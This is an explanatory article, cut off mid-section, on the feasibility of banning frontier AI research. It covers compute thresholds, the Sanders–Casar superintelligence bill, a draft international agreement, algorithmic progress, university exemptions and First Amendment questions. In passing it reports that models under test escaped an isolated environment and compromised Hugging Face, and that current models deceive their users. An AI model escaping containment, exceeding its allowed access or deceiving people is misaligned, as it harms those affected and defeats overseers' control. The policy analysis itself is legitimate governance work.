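# Is a complete ban on frontier AI research realistic, and how does its feasibility compare with weaker regulation?

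## What would a complete ban on frontier AI research forbid?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work that produces their successors. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). General-purpose systems can do many kinds of tasks, unlike software with a single job, such as the program that steers a self-driving car. A complete ban would prohibit all further development of frontier systems, including training new models and research that improves training, in both companies and universities.

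People use the word "ban" for several of the restrictions that lawmakers and campaigners have proposed for frontier AI. Some would temporarily halt the largest projects. Others would outlaw one hypothetical end product but leave most of the research leading up to it unrestricted. How feasible a ban looks depends heavily on which restriction people mean.

### How frontier AI advances

At the core of a modern AI system is a list of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says there are hundreds of billions to trillions of them. A computer sets the weights during training, rather than engineers choosing them. It runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, so that the model's outputs come closer to the desired ones. Using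 the finished model is called inference, and a law can ban training without banning inference.

Developers get better models by using more computing power (compute), better algorithms, or more and better data. Compute is the easiest of these to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb is

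C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

These operations run on specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A well-run training job reaches perhaps half that speed.

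A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold permits stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues take the historical rate to be a threefold drop each year. If that rate holds, a developer who stays at the threshold can, after two years, build a model that would originally have taken nine times as much compute.

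### Seven levels of restriction and four tests

Proposals for controlling frontier AI fall on a rough scale of severity. Superintelligence, which first appears at level 6 of the scale, is AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal texts define it in other ways and the differences matter. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that lasts until a set date or until set conditions are met.

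| Level | Measure | What a developer may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure | Build or release a frontier model without reporting specified facts about it |
| 2 | Testing and audit | Release a model without safety tests or an outside check |
| 3 | Licensing, or a power to block a model | Go ahead without a regulator's approval, or against its veto |
| 4 | Mandatory waiting periods | Move to the next stage before a fixed interval has passed |
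| 5 | Pause above a compute threshold | Train anything above the threshold until the pause ends |
| 6 | Permanent prohibition of superintelligence, or a cap on training | Build superintelligence at all, or train beyond a fixed ceiling |
| 7 | Complete ban | Carry out frontier AI research or training anywhere, universities included |

The levels are not strictly nested. If a country permanently prohibited superintelligence and did nothing else, its companies could keep training larger models without publishing a safety plan or asking anyone's permission, as long as nobody judged the result superintelligent. A level 5 pause would stop that training immediately. Licensing can cover models already on the market, which a cap on new training does not affect. One bill can also combine several levels. The number indicates only the most severe thing a measure forbids.

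A measure is feasible if a legislature or a group of states can adopt it, it will survive in court, officials can enforce it, and it will last through changes of government and technology. Enforcing an international rule depends on verification, the means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules.

A ban on superintelligence alone might win a vote because it would not stop any product now on sale. For years there would be no violations to enforce it against, so its adoption would be poor evidence that the same legislature could shut down a working laboratory.

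### How the demand grew

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 3 September he announced a bill near the top of the scale, which would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American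 politician to seek an outright ban on it. The same day two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which barely reaches the bottom of the scale because, as Common Dreams reported, it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate version of his bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Both bills are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

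The House bill applies to "advanced" AI systems, which generally means those that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill for a federal evaluation programme, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Without the yearly adjustment, the House bill's rule would loosen as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, the department would have to cut the threshold to a third each year to keep covering models of the same ability, and it would reach 10²⁴ in about two years.

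According to The Standard, the bill would impose a pause until the department is fully staffed and has its safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. (Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adjusts a finished model.) On that account, models already on sale could stay on sale, but if the bill makes no exception for repairs, their makers could not retrain them to fix a fault. The pause also has no fixed end date, so a president could shorten it by hiring fast and issuing thin rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

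After the pause, covered development would resume under a permit system. Under the rules described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the department before development begins and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet, or have its owner modify or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This permit system is a strict form of level 3. A company whose application was approved could train a model larger than any that exists now, as long as the model fell short of superintelligence and lacked the dangerous capabilities described below.

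The **permanent prohibition** would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. Its scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar's announcement on 3 September, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower and covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The bill as introduced follows the narrower version, since The Standard reports that a system must surpass human abilities across most fields.

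Dropping the word "match" makes a large difference to what the ban would cover. Axios reported that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI at about the human level. Under "match or exceed", a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman to argue that a product already on the market was illegal, whereas under "exceeds", OpenAI would have the obvious defence that matching human ability is not exceeding it. The early summary could therefore support a ban on the present frontier, while the later text looks more like a ban on models that may come next.

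Every version's definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, a category in which the sponsors include overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this criterion while remaining worse than people at most things. Proving in court that it does would be harder, because the capability has to be shown without letting the system exercise it.

The clause with the widest potential reach has had less attention. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.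 Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A literal reading of "deceive" could therefore extend the ban to much of what companies sell today. The sponsors do not seem to want that. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide writes of restrictions on "certain" systems with dangerous capabilities and concludes that existing chatbots would not automatically become illegal. Still, a department that wanted to read the clause broadly would have some room to do so, and a court would have to decide how much.

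People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. According to Tom's Guide, this applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals not backed by a company. The Standard adds that other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

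The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls for the same purpose. Its prohibitions would apply within the United States whether or not any other country agreed.

On the scale, the bill is a level 5 pause followed by level 3 licensing, with a level 6 prohibition running alongside both. It falls well short of level 7 because its prohibitions apply to systems, mainly those above a certain size. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the 10²⁵ trigger would not prevent it from testing the idea on small models and publishing it, even during the pause. The bill would bind universities on the same terms as companies, since the sponsors' wording covers any "person or entity", but few university projects come anywhere near 10²⁵ operations. Once the department was running, the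 bill would allow most of what it had stopped on its first day to resume under permit.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of an international agreement, with a commentary. The institute is an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. No government sponsors the draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist. But it describes a very strict regime in far more detail than the slogans on either side of the debate do.

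The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The central rule sets two thresholds for training compute. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the training run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely. The coalition could change both thresholds later.

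The agreement's upper threshold is low enough to make it illegal to retrain two open-weight models from 2025, neither of which was that year's most powerful system. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both fall below the American bill's 10²⁵ trigger, so under that bill a company could train similar models during the pause. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the threshold too high could be an irreversible mistake.

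A rule about hardware supports the rule about training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not touch a gaming computer or most small firms. The table shows how it relates to the various thresholds, if each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. (Training at 8-bit precision, which some developers use, could roughly halve the figures.)

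| Training compute | What begins there | Time on 16 H100s | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring, Scher and colleagues | two weeks | 2 or 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition, Scher and colleagues | 4 years | 230 |
| 10²⁵ | Pause, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 40 years | 2,300 |
| 10²⁶ | Evaluation, the 2025 risk evaluation bill | 400 years | 23,000 |

The limit on private clusters makes the 10²⁴ threshold much easier to enforce than the 10²² one. Someone secretly using the largest legal private cluster would need years to reach 10²⁴, by which time the result would probably be out of date, but could pass 10²² in two weeks. Between the two thresholds, the agreement has to rely on people asking for permission or on inspectors finding out by other means.

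Existing models would stay in use, which Scher and colleagues present as one of the plan's main concessions. Monitors would check that large clusters were running finished models and not training new ones, and the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to support these checks.

But the effect of this concession depends on which models exist when a ban begins. Writing in 2025, they add that once someone has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, controls on training are no longer enough and governments must control inference too. In July 2026, as MeriTalk recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That intrusion was far from a catastrophe for humanity, but it makes it harder to assume that "existing models" are still the fairly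 harmless set they were when the draft appeared. Every year of delay adds stronger systems to the exempt list.

Besides capping training, the coalition would restrict research, which the American bill does not closely match. It would forbid or monitor research that advances frontier AI or weakens verification. Scher and colleagues would apply this to certain work in machine learning and might later extend it to other approaches to AI if those began to look like routes to superintelligence. They include research because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exemptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Even permitted training in the middle range would have to use approved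 methods, and a novel algorithm in such a run would count as evidence of forbidden research.

The restrictions have no fixed end date and might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a research field with years of demonstrated success at alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Strictly speaking, this makes the agreement a moratorium, but it still belongs at level 6 because it sets a fixed ceiling on training for an indefinite time and its research provisions extend partly into level 7.

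Scher and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than the bill does, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An AI that beat humans in most fields but failed badly in the rest would meet the bill's definition but not theirs. In practice, the stricter definition matters little to their plan, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or 16 chips can be applied without deciding whether a given system is superintelligent. In the bill, the definition is part of a criminal offence, and a defendant facing 20 years would contest its wording.

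### What level 7 would add

The agreement is closer to a complete ban than its description as a set of narrow restrictions might suggest. If the cap held and the research rules worked, the frontier would stay roughly where it was on the day the agreement took effect. General-purpose training below 10²⁴ FLOP by known methods would remain legal, as would research outside the restricted topics, but neither is guaranteed to be harmless. Scher and colleagues expect algorithms and data to keep improving until the agreement comes into force, so a model trained at the cap on that day could be much more capable than one trained with the same compute now. A level 7 ban would have to close this loophole, either with a lower cap or by prohibiting the training of general-purpose models of any size that might advance the frontier.

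A complete ban would also have to make research itself an offence, which would require a legal definition of frontier research that covers an idea before anyone has built anything with it. A training run uses chips and electricity, which leave evidence, and its size can be measured, but an idea for a better algorithm may begin on a whiteboard, where it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary statistics. The American bill avoids this problem almost entirely by regulating systems, and Scher and colleagues reduce it by limiting the forbidden topics and exempting applications.

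A complete ban concerns development, so on its face it would not forbid using existing models. But the drafters would almost certainly have to forbid using them to design new ones, since a company allowed to run a powerful model for any purpose could have it design the next model. The ban would then have to cover some inference, and someone would have to check what people were asking their models to do. Casar's remarks on recursive self-improvement refer to the same activity, though his bill addresses it by restricting models that have the capability.

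Scher and colleagues consider a stricter hardware policy than the one they recommend, in which governments would decommission existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that decided to break the agreement would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene, whereas it might be able to move quickly if the chips were still in place. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring instead, to try to balance political viability against effectiveness. Decommissioning would also end most large-scale use of existing models, which the definition of a complete ban does not require.

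## Could a ban leave universities alone?

A ban that applied only to companies would meet less resistance than one that also covered universities. Few university groups train anything near the frontier, so exempting them would leave little frontier training outside the ban. But universities also publish methods that anyone can use, and better methods undo a limit on compute by letting developers build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research in their draft agreement, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea".

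Whether a ban could exempt universities depends largely on how long it must last. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A six-month pause could therefore leave universities alone. For a ban meant to last decades, the answer depends on how fast algorithms improve and who improves them.

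### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text, and uses a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of between 1.8-fold and fivefold each year.

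Other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, cites a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

Estimates from newer models tend to be higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Barnett work.) Unlike the estimate from Ho and colleagues, that range includes post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version called it an overestimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons of models, but individual results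 range from twofold to 400-fold, and its authors consider the method quite unreliable.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, concludes that the gain is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the problem, and its drafters would also have to restrict how text is selected and cleaned.

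MIRI's figure measures how little compute a developer needs to match what a leading company has already built. This is relevant to a compute cap because the worry is that someone below the cap will reach abilities that once took far more compute. Developers may catch up faster partly by training small models on the outputs of large ones, which would still be possible under a ban that left existing models in use.

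Progress can also come in jumps. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7), which equals nearly two years of average progress.

### What sixteen chips could do

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. In a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the cluster does

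16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

At this speed it needs about five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴. But if efficiency improves by a factor g every year, the owner can wait for better methods and then train for one year. That run will match a model that takes T operations today after a wait of

t = ln(T ÷ 2 × 10²³) ÷ ln g years.

With T = 10²⁴ and g = 3, the wait is ln 5 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.5 years. Training takes another year, so the model would exist about two and a half years from now. The table gives the wait for other rates and for larger models.

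| Yearly gain in efficiency | To match 10²⁴ FLOP today | To match 10²⁵ | To match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months | 1.5 years |

One invention as good as the transformer would remove the wait in the first column, because a 7.2-fold gain would more than cover the cluster's fivefold shortfall.

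The most doubtful assumption is that progress would continue at its old rate after a ban closed the companies responsible for much of it. The calculation also assumes that the owner can learn every new method, though companies keep many of theirs secret, and that methods proven on huge runs work equally well on this smaller one. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. Other assumptions make the estimated wait too long. If the cluster instead used 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in two years, and the 1.5-year wait would fall to under eight months.

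A government could lower the limits every year instead of restricting research. If progress were threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and would then have to cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. So unless progress slows a great deal once the companies stop, a government would have to either restrict some research or eventually inspect people's homes.

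### Who could make the discoveries

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how much a compute cap would slow research. He listed 36 methods used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate the hardware and total compute needed to develop each method. About half needed less hardware than 8 H100s. One of the 36 is the transformer, whose inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips of an older type. All their published experiments together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours.

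These figures understate what the researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything companies did not publish. The amount of hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers who had plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that scarcity would push them towards methods that need less compute.

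Many academics have fewer than eight H100s. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that they typically had one to eight chips at a time, often older and slower ones, for days or weeks. A few universities have far more. The same year, Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s and the University of Texas at Austin one of 600. If the Texas cluster were devoted to a single training run, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. So even if universities were exempt from research rules, the cap itself would still have to apply to them.

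Only 7 of the 36 methods in Barnett's list came from academic groups. Five of them needed less than three H100s' worth of hardware. The exceptions were a way of using high-quality data late in training, which took more than 10²³ FLOP, and a way of spreading long texts across many chips, which was tested on the equivalent of about 400 H100s.

As a crude guess, suppose that a fifth of the methods means a fifth of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Universities working alone would then improve efficiency by about 25% a year, and the 16-chip owner would wait seven years to match today's 10²⁴ model instead of one and a half. This would be a strong argument for an exemption if the academic share stayed the same, but it would probably grow. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. If a ban made their work a crime at companies but not at universities,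 many would look for university posts, and investors might fund those posts.

### Ideas that fail at scale

The strongest argument for leaving universities alone is that small experiments are a poor guide to what works in large models. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small tests but scale poorly. Scher expects academics and other researchers with few resources to progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if they progress at all.

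*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) supports this with experiments. The team trained small transformers with and without particular improvements, and compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that it would be 352-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

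They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to this change of design and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both gains depend on scale. At very small scales, they could find less than a hundredfold improvement from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000-fold. A hundredfold improvement over that period is about 1.5-fold a year, which would lengthen the 16-chip owner's wait to four years.

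Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those set by regulators, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also conclude that researchers without large clusters may fail to recognise an important idea, because a method that works better on large models could look worse on small ones.

I would not rely on the slow rate at small scales, because "small" in this work means about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. A year on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, provides about twenty million times the larger figure. It also provides more than ten times the 2023 compute level at which the paper estimates the 352-fold gain. That is large by the paper's standards, so the cluster's owner would get most of the benefit of methods that are already known. The paper's extrapolation also starts from models with at most 29 million weights and leaves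 out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent improvement.

The conclusion about future progress is better supported. If nobody's compute grows, one source of the measured gains disappears. But the history of the transformer suggests that researchers can invent an important method, and see some benefit from it, on modest hardware, though they need a large cluster to find out how important it is.

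DeepSeek-V3, often cited as proof that clever methods can replace chips, shows that a company short of chips can become much more efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek, working under American export controls, trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 31 million for a comparable version of Llama 3, though some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. A university group couldn't necessarily do the same, since 2.8 million chip-hours on 16 chips would take twenty years.

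### How existing laws treat universities

Current AI laws mostly leave academic research alone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development that companies or universities do before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

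New York's RAISE Act, a law on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engaged in academic research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Many large universities take in more than that, so they are exempt only because their models fall below the compute threshold. The law also created a body to plan a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would give academic researchers more computing power.

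These exemptions are weak precedents for a ban. Exempting a university from a disclosure law deprives the public of one safety report, but a university exempt from a ban could publish a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, which would let everyone subject to the compute cap train more capable models. A legislature that wanted a lasting ban would therefore have to include university research, which lawmakers have so far taken the most care to protect.

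### Where a line could run

The draft by Scher and colleagues sorts research by what it is likely to achieve. Its restricted list includes:

- training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically cut the compute they need
- ways of spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities
- better AI chips, and better ways of making them

The exemption for specialised applications covers fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. An international office would decide which restricted topics to forbid and which to monitor, and it could revise that division later. One clause would particularly affect universities because it forbids helping prohibited research by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The clause could apply to a graduate course on efficient training.

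General methods have many uses, which makes it difficult for a ban to spare other research. One of the seven academic methods in Barnett's list is AdamW, which adjusts a network's weights during training. It works for a model that reads medical scans just as it does for a chatbot. Another, a technique for dividing work within a chip, comes from a 2014 paper about simulating the chemistry of combustion, and DeepSeek's engineers adopted it ten years later. No reviewer in 2014 would have put that paper on a list of dangerous AI research. Chip designers and physicists would have similar trouble with the hardware clauses, since the chips that train language models also run scientific simulations.

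Safety research is the hardest case. The draft ties the end of the ban to progress in alignment, so a ban that stopped alignment research could accidentally become permanent. But many safety methods also make models more useful. Gundlach and colleagues list constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow written principles, among the methods that enable new capabilities.

Under the draft, researchers could still study existing models, look for deception in them and test ways of controlling them. But training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved methods. Without special permission, a researcher with a new method for training models to be honest could test it only on runs below 10²² FLOP. Success at that scale would be weak evidence that the method would work on superintelligence, for the same reason that small experiments mislead capability researchers.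 A workable ban would need a fast way to approve such tests, run by people who could recognize when a safety grant application describes a capability method.

A line based on the size of experiments would be clearer, but a limit of 8 H100s would have allowed about half of Barnett's 36 methods. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting the funding and publication of dangerous research, because they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These restrictions would affect universities quickly, since universities depend on grants and papers, but in the United States they would face obstacles under free-speech law.

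Academics are divided, and their support for restrictions usually stops short of a complete research ban. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, all signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The 2023 pause letter, which he and Bengio also signed, called for other AI research to continue with more attention to safety.

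On the other side, Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and then also Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the 2023 letter that governments should regulate products and leave research and development alone. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote in 2024 that SB 1047, a Californian safety bill far milder than a ban, would hurt academic research by discouraging companies from releasing open models. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported that bill, which the governor vetoed. Their signatures are good evidence that some leading academics would accept limits on what companies build, but they did not ask a government in any of these documents to forbid research in their own departments.

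## Would the courts allow a ban?

American courts would probably accept a limit on the size of training runs more readily than a rule against publishing a better training method, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Publishing is speech, training a model is mostly conduct, and research falls somewhere between the two. No court has ruled on a ban of this kind, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about encryption, DVDs, 3D-printed guns and the hydrogen bomb.

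Courts review some laws far more strictly than others. For an ordinary economic regulation, the government only has to show that the rule is rationally linked to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins. If a law burdens speech without regard to its content, as a noise limit does, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A law that singles out speech for its content faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

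Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something in the first place. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Lawyers now commonly treat that phrase as the test for prior restraints.

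### Is a training run speech?

A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation, whatever the model is for. The government would likely argue, according to Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, that such a rule targets computation and affects artists and other users only incidentally. A court that agreed would apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important government interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify easily.

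Industry lawyers would answer that a language model is a kind of speech. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. The Supreme Court there treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Engineers also choose the text they train a model on, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis concludes that laws targeting the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, similarly argues that the right to editorial control covers a company's choice of training data, alignment goals and guardrails.

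Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees, arguing that weights are instructions to a machine and that even a skilled engineer cannot read an idea in them. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used in training, because people write, read and discuss them. Paradis takes nearly the opposite view and would give most algorithms only intermediate protection, as instructions for doing something. A complete ban needs both a cap on training and restrictions on methods. The cap is more vulnerable to legal challenge if Paradis is right, and the restrictions are more vulnerable if Mark and Scher are right.

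The status of weights may not determine whether courts would allow a compute cap, though, because a company below the cap could still train a model on any text and with any political slant. The industry's better precedent might be *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of these materials each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. A compute cap also restricts an input to expression and affects only a few large firms. But Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general. If the danger from AI comes from large training runs, the government has no comparable alternative to restricting them.

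The cap would be harder to defend under strict scrutiny. It would block a large model built only to translate Latin along with one that could design a virus, and a judge might ask why the government could not test for the dangerous ability instead. The government's best reply is that nobody can test a model until it exists. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution and did not require proof that an attack was imminent.

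Scholars disagree about how much First Amendment protection for a chatbot's output would help its developers. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) argues that many outputs are protected speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and the case then settled. Even if Lyons is right, a ban on training future models would still let users read everything current models produce. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, a blog post sympathetic to the industry, predicts that the Supreme Court would side with the government anyway.

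### What the code cases decided

Opponents of a ban often argue that "code is speech", a slogan from a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. American law treated encryption software as a munition, and the State Department refused to let him export the program or the paper describing it. A federal trial judge ruled in his favor.

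In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the version that a machine runs.

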